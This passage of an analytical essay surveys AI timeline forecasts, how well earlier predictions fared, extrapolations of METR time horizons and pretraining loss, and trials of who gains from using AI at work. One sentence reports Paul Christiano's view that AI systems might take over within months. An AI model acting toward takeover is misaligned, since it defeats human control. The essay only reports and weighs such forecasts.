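Heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in early 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Wladawsky-Berger puts the range for industry leaders at 2026 to 2029. These leaders raise money on the promise of rapid progress, which is a reason to treat their forecasts with caution, but they also see models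 that outsiders don't.

Some of the gap comes from different definitions. Amodei uses "almost" twice, which allows for the kind of weakness that would rule out HLMI. A model that proved theorems, wrote software and drafted contracts better than nearly everyone but misread clocks could meet Amodei's definition but would fail the AI Impacts test.

Definitions don't fully explain why forecasts differ. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. That is a strict standard, though it leaves out physical work. The participants chose to take part, so they may be unusually interested in fast progress.

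In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates forward after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause.

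Well-known sceptics seldom say that AGI will never arrive. Karpathy said in October 2025 that it was about a decade away, and a month later Sutskever estimated 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person. Both object to current methods, but their dates are earlier than LEAP's. The AI Impacts respondents who saw almost no chance of full automation by 2048 are considerably more sceptical than either of them.

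The disagreement depends largely on whether Aschenbrenner is right that AI able to do AI research could fix its own remaining weaknesses. Lifland and colleagues forecast success in a single occupation, but they expect it to speed up everything else. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 299 researchers to assess a version of this argument, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research and development. Of these researchers, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely. New answers to this question would be more informative than another set of forecast dates, since researchers in 2023 had not seen AI do much research.

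The definitions also explain why a date from one survey can't simply replace a date from another.

| Source | What counts as general | Type of standard | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, survey of 2012–13 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | Average level | 2040–2050 (even chance) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Capability floor and economic replacement | 2047 (even chance) |
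| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Capability floor and economic replacement | 2116 (even chance) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every office occupation | Near-floor for office work, with a loose limit on cost | 2050 (median, if it happens by 2100) |
| AI Futures Project, forecasts for 2025 | Every cognitive task | Capability floor without physical work | 2030 (median) |
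| Amodei, 2025 | Almost all things, compared with almost all people | High level in most areas | 2026 or 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI research only | One occupation | 2027 (likely) |

The top row comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an early survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Its respondents expected machines to match typical human performance in most professions by about the date that researchers surveyed a decade later gave for machines beating people at everything. Opinion had therefore shifted a good deal even though the dates are almost the same, because the later forecast was for a harder milestone.

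### What the surveys imply about unevenness

Hardly any surveys include a question about how uneven AI will be. Forecasts for particular skills give some indirect evidence, because experts who predict that AI will gain one skill decades before another expect it to have the first without the second for decades.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who were asked for probabilities gave a median 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, but only a 2% chance that all occupations would be automated by then. They evidently expected a long period in which AI could do some ordinary jobs but not others. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks. The combined forecast gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch or write a song that passes for a famous musician's. VentureBeat reports an estimate of 27 years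 for solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Alpöge proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026.

LEAP's panelists expected a similar delay. In the spring of 2026, the median expert thought that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but put AGI at 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. These medians imply a gap of about twenty years between AI being excellent at programming and being good at nearly all office work. This fits theories that checkable skills improve first.

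These inferences are about how long unevenness will last and give very little information about how severe it will be. A forecast that the last weakness will disappear in 2050 is compatible with many serious gaps until then, or with one minor gap that is hard to close. Each researcher in the AI Impacts survey also saw only four of the 39 tasks, so the order of the milestones combines different people's views and doesn't show what any one researcher expected.

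Researchers could ask experts directly about AI's profile of abilities. For each of the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues, every respondent would estimate the percentage of adults that the best AI system will outperform in 2030 and in 2035. The lowest of the ten estimates for each year would be a forecast of the capability floor, and the gap between the lowest and the highest would show how uneven the respondent expects AI's abilities to remain.

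## How earlier forecasts fared and what current trends imply

A forecast for 2035 deserves more trust if the people who made it were right about 2025 and 2026. Many predictions for those years can now be checked, and they were much less accurate for some AI skills than for others.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. Todd is also a member of LEAP, a panel of 339 experts described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), so his own forecasts need to be distinguished from the panel's.

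### Mathematics and programming

The largest error was about famous open problems in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the Riemann proof followed in November. A median of 2054 allows some chance of an early solution, so one solution alone wouldn't show that the researchers had judged badly. But Todd reports that AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October. He had put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%, because he expected AI to find new insights much harder than difficult problems with known answers.

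On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and most of the panel expected less. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. These two scores aren't fully comparable, because Epoch AI released a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The corrections probably raised later scores, but the 40% score predates them and already exceeded Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

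LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of hard programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert predicted a top score of 14% on its hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of questions. According to a comment on the institute's post, the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 53% would mean eight. A few lucky answers could change the score a lot, but both figures are far above the 14% forecast for 2026.

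The error may have come from the panel's forecast of time horizons. The panelists answered in April and May 2026. The longest published 80% horizon was 1.5 hours until May 8, when METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, before the survey closed. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Todd says that "most" expected three hours and that AI got there in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures show that the result was above the public's median but slightly below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

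An increase in the horizon from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. That matches the long-run trend up to 2025, but horizons had been growing faster since 2024.

| Measure | LEAP panel | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | 23% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
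| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | Range included the result | 5.7% |

Todd attributes his early errors partly to splitting the difference between the old trend and the faster new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2% to 8% in one year and to 32% in the next. Someone who extends the first year's gain in a straight line would expect only 14%. The curve has to flatten as it approaches 100%, but the forecast is far too low by then.

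People who follow AI closely made the same mistakes. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She now guessed more than 100 hours.

But forecasters didn't always underestimate progress on checkable skills. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey that covered a single year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They underestimated the score on the hacking test Cybench by 20 points but overestimated the score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% when the result was 81%.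 OpenAI's o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% before the forecasts for that test were made, which may have alerted forecasters to the faster trend.

### Grading AI 2027

"AI 2027", published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then quickly becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It includes enough dated, numerical predictions to be graded. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026), estimates a pace for each quantitative prediction. A pace of 1 means reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as the scenario.

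OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, its valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025. It actually reached that level in October, so the increase took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

Averaged across all the categories, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised that to about 75%. The estimate also depends on the averaging method. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over individual predictions instead of categories in February, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse indicator.

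Individual measures also varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the underlying model, but only 0.66 times the pace on the published graph, which contained an error.

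At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's progress from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo think slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it further. They graded their own scenario, which is a reason for caution, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet for others to check. The scenario was a quarter to a third too fast, but it still did better than the forecast by researchers who expected a famous theorem to take until the 2050s.

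### Do the errors form a pattern?

One hypothesis is that forecasters underestimate AI's performance on skills that a program can check, but make more accurate forecasts about employment, economic output and physical work. Older forecasts support the first part of this hypothesis. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament, whose participants underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters among them gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one that July.

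The second half is harder to test. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and he finds none. But this was an easy forecast, because large effects within 18 months would be extraordinary for any technology. Revenue is a clearer measure, and it counts against the hypothesis. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

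Few forecasts about physical work can be scored yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the superforecaster's forecast for driverless ride-hailing in 2027 as 2.2% and the median expert's as 7.3%. The result will show whether cautious forecasts are more accurate for robots than they were for mathematics.

Predictions that AI would replace people have often expected it too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent claims, five of which had come due by September. Only the prediction that AI would win an Olympiad medal came true. The failed predictions included claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't represent forecasters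 in general. Still, this pattern fits the hypothesis that AI is better at narrow tasks than at general work.

Grading forecasts before their target dates have passed creates another bias. If AI reaches a milestone early, we know immediately that a 2030 forecast was too slow, but we can't know that one was too fast until 2030 has passed. Any review written in 2026 will therefore find more forecasts that were too slow. This bias can't explain the failures on questions whose fixed dates have passed, such as the 2025 Olympiad, but it weakens the case for moving every forecast date earlier.

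Overall, the evidence supports the half of the hypothesis about checkable skills, with exceptions such as SWE-bench, and says little about the other half. What that means for the savant profile depends on how the remaining forecasts turn out:

- If forecasts for ordinary work prove about right, AI will be more uneven than experts expected, because its strongest skills arrived decades early while the weaker ones keep to the old schedule.
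- If those forecasts also prove too slow, the capability floor will rise sooner than the surveys imply, and the savant profile may be a short phase.
- If they prove too fast, AI could remain brilliant at mathematics and unreliable at everyday work well beyond 2050.

Employment data alone are not enough to judge how capable AI is. Companies may take years to adopt a capable system, so the job market could stay stable at very different levels of AI ability.

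### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index and a coding index called WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and compared how well they predicted later results. This is a better test than fitting a curve to all the data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

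Separate straight lines for reasoning models and older models predicted best on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

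Epoch warns that the measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. Its finding therefore supports the theory that AI improves first at skills whose results can be checked, but it doesn't show that progress on the weaker skills has sped up too.

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI itself, but this estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace before October 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's long-running thread, offers another explanation. OpenAI's pace about doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same a year later. If each company got a one-time boost from the same kind of training, the industry hasn't sped up twice, and there is less reason to expect a third jump.

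### What pretraining loss shows

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of record. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should track how well their models predict text before any reinforcement learning. The measure is the loss,

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e to the power L, in this case 2. Lower is better for both.

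OpenAI measured 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the models' loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the slower rate raises the probability a model typically assigns to the right token by about 2% a year, and the faster rate raises it by about 17%.

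The seven-fold change doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that time, models went from weak to excellent at mathematics. The loss reflects almost none of this improvement because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz, who reports this concern, doubts it. OpenAI's sample of text was small, and the company changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4.

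Even if the break is real, it may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. A company that is catching up will improve quickly for a while, but its pace during that period is a poor guide to later years.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this difference, which is that models vary in how well they use a series of output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, but a model may write thousands of tokens while working on a problem, so an improvement in prediction needn't bring an equal improvement on long tasks.

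Faster pretraining could affect how uneven AI's abilities are, because pretraining covers almost everything people write about, not just subjects with checkable answers. But OpenAI measured the loss on code, which is already one of AI's strongest areas. Publishing the loss separately for letters, conversations and medical notes would show whether the improvement is broad.

### A time horizon in 2030

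A trend can be extended with a short formula. If a horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 and uses doubling times of seven and four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and a little over four months since 2023.

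| April of | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 2027 | 10 hours | 25 hours |
| 2028 | 33 hours | 198 hours |
| 2029 | 110 hours | 1,590 hours |
| 2030 | 359 hours | 12,700 hours |

Working time of 359 hours is about nine weeks at 40 hours a week, and 12,700 hours is more than six years at 2,000 hours a year. With a doubling time of three months, the 2030 figure would be about a century of work. Both columns pass eight hours before April 2027, while the median LEAP expert expected this by 2030.

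The extrapolation assumes several things that may not hold:

- The doubling time stays constant for four years, with neither a slowdown from limited computing power nor a speed-up from AI doing research.
- The starting figure is right. This matters less than it seems, since an error by a factor of 2.3 would move every date by only five to eight months.
- Future work is as well defined and easy to check as METR's software tasks.
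- Very long tasks are still single tasks. Cotra points out that people split month-long projects into smaller pieces, so an AI that could do 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects by dividing them up. But dividing a six-month project well could itself take two months of skilled work.

The table also does not directly cover weaker fields, where horizons are shorter but, in METR's tests, have grown at similar rates. Suppose a field's horizon is a hundredth of the software horizon and doubles equally fast. The ratio would stay the same, but the weaker field would reach any given horizon 27 months after software if both doubled every four months, or 47 months after if both doubled every seven. AI could therefore remain just as uneven, measured by the ratio of horizons, while every field reached useful levels within a few years of the strongest.

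### The case for slower change

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) defends scepticism about superintelligence within a few years. He argues that extreme predictions seldom come true, so a prediction of the largest transformation in human history should require very strong evidence. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly, but thinks it could improve itself more slowly, produce more uneven and less powerful systems, and change society more gradually than enthusiasts expect.

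Williams concedes that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive and that enthusiasts seem to have forecast AI capabilities more accurately than sceptics. Superforecasters, who are known for relying on how often similar events happened in the past, did especially badly on AI benchmarks. But these forecasts were mostly about test results, while Williams's argument is about the whole economy, where the boldest predictions have so far failed. A person can accept the rapid progress in mathematics and still expect hospitals and law firms to change slowly.

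The AI100 panel warned that the next five years could be as surprising as the last five, which would make precise dates hard to predict. The scored forecasts partly support this, since even specialists were off by decades on mathematics. But the errors on checkable skills were mostly in the same direction, so forecasters can correct for them.

### A forecast for ten years

These records suggest forecasting each kind of skill separately. For mathematics, programming and other work that a program can grade, survey dates beyond the early 2030s are probably too late. For judgment, dealing with people and physical work, the record is too limited to justify moving the dates earlier, and the experts' wide ranges are still appropriate.

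How uneven AI will be in 2036 depends mainly on how fast its weaker skills are improving now, which hardly anyone measures. In the earlier example, a field's horizon was a hundredth of the software horizon, or about two minutes in April 2026. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 4,500 hours by April 2036, more than two years of work. If it doubled every 14 months, it would reach only 12 hours. AI could then handle very long software projects but struggle with tasks in that field that take a person more than a day or two.

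## Trials of who gains from using AI

If AI stays this uneven, how much people gain from it will depend partly on whether they can tell its good work from its bad work. Researchers have tested this by comparing how people do tasks with and without AI. The weakest workers gained most in some trials, and the strongest gained most in others.

### Consultants with GPT-4

In spring 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran the experiment that introduced the term "jagged frontier" with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2023). The researchers had each consultant do a first task without AI, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on how to write prompts.

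About half of the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe in 18 steps, from listing ideas to writing a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could do this kind of work from simple prompts. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reported a quality gain of more than 40% in its 2023 working paper version and 32% in its published version. On a ten-point scale, the average grade was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with both GPT-4 and the course.

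Consultants who had scored below average on the first task improved their scores by 43%, and those above average by 17%. This comparison probably exaggerates how much AI helped the weaker half, because some of them had done worse than usual on the first task and would have improved anyway. Across all three groups, a consultant who scored one point higher than a colleague on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, so the gap between the two halves would probably have narrowed even without AI.

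The other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential to grow. Their spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant just pasted in the instructions and files.

| | Correct recommendation | Time spent, compared with no AI |
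|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 18% less |
| GPT-4 and the course | 60% | 30% less |

The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the difference between them and the group without AI is too large for that. Graders who didn't know the correct answer found the recommendations written with AI more coherent, including the wrong ones, so a manager reading those would have had little warning. The researchers chose this one task so that the model would fail, so the result shows that AI can make skilled people worse at their own job, but not how often this happens.

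### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. An assistant built on GPT-3 read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't.

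The assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more per hour than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

The assistant's training probably explains this pattern. Its developer gave extra weight to the chats of top performers, so everyone else could learn their methods from its suggestions. The top performers had little to learn from their own methods, though they too followed more of the suggestions over time.

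Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found signs of lasting learning. During outages of a few minutes or hours, agents who had followed the assistant's advice closely still finished chats faster than they had before the assistant was introduced. Agents who had usually ignored the advice did not improve in this way. The outages were rare, so the estimates are rough.

Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so this was not a randomized trial. The company also ran a small randomized pilot with about 50 agents, and the results were similar. But the researchers had no records of the pilot's control group, so they compared its users with all other agents without the assistant.

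### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR's first trial with programmers, found that AI slowed developers down, the opposite of what nearly everyone expected. The 16 developers, who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

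Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The figures below are for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they could recognize bad code. But they spent time writing prompts, waiting for output, and reading and repairing it, and they didn't notice that this took more time than the AI saved. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. The trial included no beginners, so it can't show whether someone new to the same projects would have gained.

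METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. The uncertainty ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both are consistent with no effect.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found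 it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

### Business owners and patients

People in customer support and programming usually find out fairly soon whether an answer worked, but small business owners may never learn whether advice was good. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, describes a trial with 640 business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly gave half of them a GPT-4-based assistant on WhatsApp and gave the others standard training guides.

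The assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with it, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to come from how they used the advice. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, the assistant gave three to five recommendations per question. Struggling owners more often acted on generic ones, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can reduce profit without solving the underlying problem. Successful owners more often chose changes that suited their business. One prepared backup power for blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to an internet café.

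David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people "need expertise as a complement to AI access". That is plausible, but money could also explain part of the difference. An owner who can't afford a generator may cut prices because doing so requires no cash up front, rather than because of poor judgment.

The medical study is the clearest case of a model that did much better alone than with its users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine.

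People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition. Transcripts of their conversations show where the models' knowledge failed to make it into their answers.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| The model talks with a participant and mentions the condition | About 69% |
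| The participant includes it in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss at the second stage came from incomplete questions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The loss at the third stage was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were relevant, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

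The models also caused some of the trouble. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to get emergency care. This is an example of brittleness. A participant who saw only the first answer could not have known that a slightly different message would have produced the second.

Medical training doesn't fully solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. The doctors apparently rejected or overlooked good answers from the model.

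### Three separate skills

Using AI well takes at least three skills, and these trials suggest that people can have one without the others.

One skill is asking for the right thing, which includes giving the model the facts it needs. Many participants in the medical study lacked this skill because they didn't know which symptoms mattered. A doctor would have questioned them, but the chatbots often didn't find out enough.

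Another skill is knowing which tasks the system does badly. This is hard because its abilities are uneven. The researchers designed the shoe launch and the brand analysis to be about equally complex, but GPT-4 helped with the shoe launch and misled many consultants on the brand analysis. The consultants couldn't easily tell in advance which kind of task they had. The programmers in METR's first trial had the same problem and were still mistaken about their own work after weeks of experience.

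The third skill is recognizing a wrong answer. Even someone who knows the system's weak areas needs it, because a brittle model sometimes fails at tasks it usually does well. This skill depends mostly on knowledge of the subject, while the other two also take experience with AI.

Training people in one skill may not improve the others. The course on prompts slightly improved the consultants' shoe plans, but the group that took it made the most mistakes on the brand analysis and spent the least time on it. Perhaps learning to write better prompts made them trust the AI's answers more.

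People also need to use the skills they have. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants solved the brand analysis, so most of those who got it wrong with GPT-4 could probably have found the mistake. They seem to have stopped looking once they had a convincing answer.

### What an unnoticed error costs

A small example shows how much the ability to spot errors can matter. Suppose an office gives an AI model 100 questions that its staff could answer correctly but slowly. The model gets 90 right, and each right answer saves $10 of working time.

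One user checks every answer, which costs $2 each time, and catches nine of the ten errors. This user answers those nine questions by hand, so they save nothing, and one error gets through. Another user can't tell right answers from wrong ones and passes on all 100. The total gain from using AI is

gain = 90 × $10 − cost of checking − missed errors × cost of an error.

| | Each missed error costs $20 | Each missed error costs $200 |
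|---|---|---|
| User who spots errors | $680 | $500 |
| User who can't | $700 | −$1,100 |

When errors cost little, checking is barely worth the trouble, and the user who can't spot errors does slightly better than the one who can. But with the same model, the unskilled user starts to lose money once an error costs more than $90, while the skilled user can tolerate errors that cost up to $700.

Being too suspicious costs money too. If the careful user also rejected half of the right answers and redid that work by hand, the gain in the last column would fall from $500 to $50. The doctors who did worse than the model alone may have rejected some of its right answers.

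The example assumes that the staff make no mistakes without AI. Suppose instead that the user who can't spot errors would have answered 20 of the 100 questions wrong. With the model, only ten are wrong, which saves $2,000 if each error costs $200. The faster work saves another $900, for a total gain of $2,900. So a person who can't check a model's work may still benefit from it, as long as the model makes fewer mistakes than that person would.

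### Novices or experts?

This largely explains why some trials favor novices and others favor experts. New support agents had a lot of room to improve, and a poor suggestion usually wasted only a few minutes of a chat. The assistant also spared them much of the work of using AI. Suggestions appeared automatically, so agents didn't have to write prompts. The assistant gave no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic, so agents didn't have to know all of its weak areas. They only had to decide whether to send the reply it suggested.

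The Kenyan owners and the medical participants had to describe a problem, choose among several suggestions and act on one, all on their own. A bad choice could cost a business money or delay an ambulance. People who already understood the subject had a large advantage.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) divides field experiments in a similar way. On simple tasks, AI mostly makes workers faster. For example, in a trial with over 7,000 employees of 66 companies, Microsoft's AI assistant cut the time spent on email by 31%. The review finds that workers have more difficulty using AI effectively on complex, loosely structured tasks, and it cites the Kenyan trial as evidence that more skilled workers gain more from AI on such tasks.

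Experts don't always gain from using AI on hard tasks. The programmers in METR's first trial knew their projects extremely well but lost time with AI, because they were already so fast that it had little to add. The published version of the consultant study also cites an experiment in which AI greatly improved the weakest students' scores on law school exams but lowered the scores of the strongest. Experts can catch a model's errors more easily, but the model also has to do better work to help them.

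Each trial also measured skill differently, using a test score for the consultants, past results for the support agents and profits for the Kenyan owners. None of these measures skill at using AI, and a person could rank high on one and low on another.

### Old models, short tasks and little practice

By the time researchers publish a trial, the models in it are usually out of date. The support agents used a tool based on GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021, and the final paper came out in 2025. The consultant study used the GPT-4 of 2023 and reached a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026 (Harvard Business School AI Institute, 2026). Bean and colleagues collected their data in the fall of 2024 and published in February 2026. A current model might generate better questions for a patient or pick up the information about the brands in the interviews, and the skills its users need may have changed too. The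 exact effects in these trials are therefore poor predictions for 2026. Users' mistakes, such as leaving out facts or trusting a well-written answer, are more likely to persist because they depend partly on the users.

Most of the tasks were also short. The consultants spent about five hours on the whole experiment, and METR asked its first group of developers to split up any task longer than two hours. The participants in the medical study earned £2.25 and were not ill, so they had less reason to keep asking questions than a frightened patient would. AI agents now work on projects that last days, and a user may have to judge a large finished product instead of one reply at a time.

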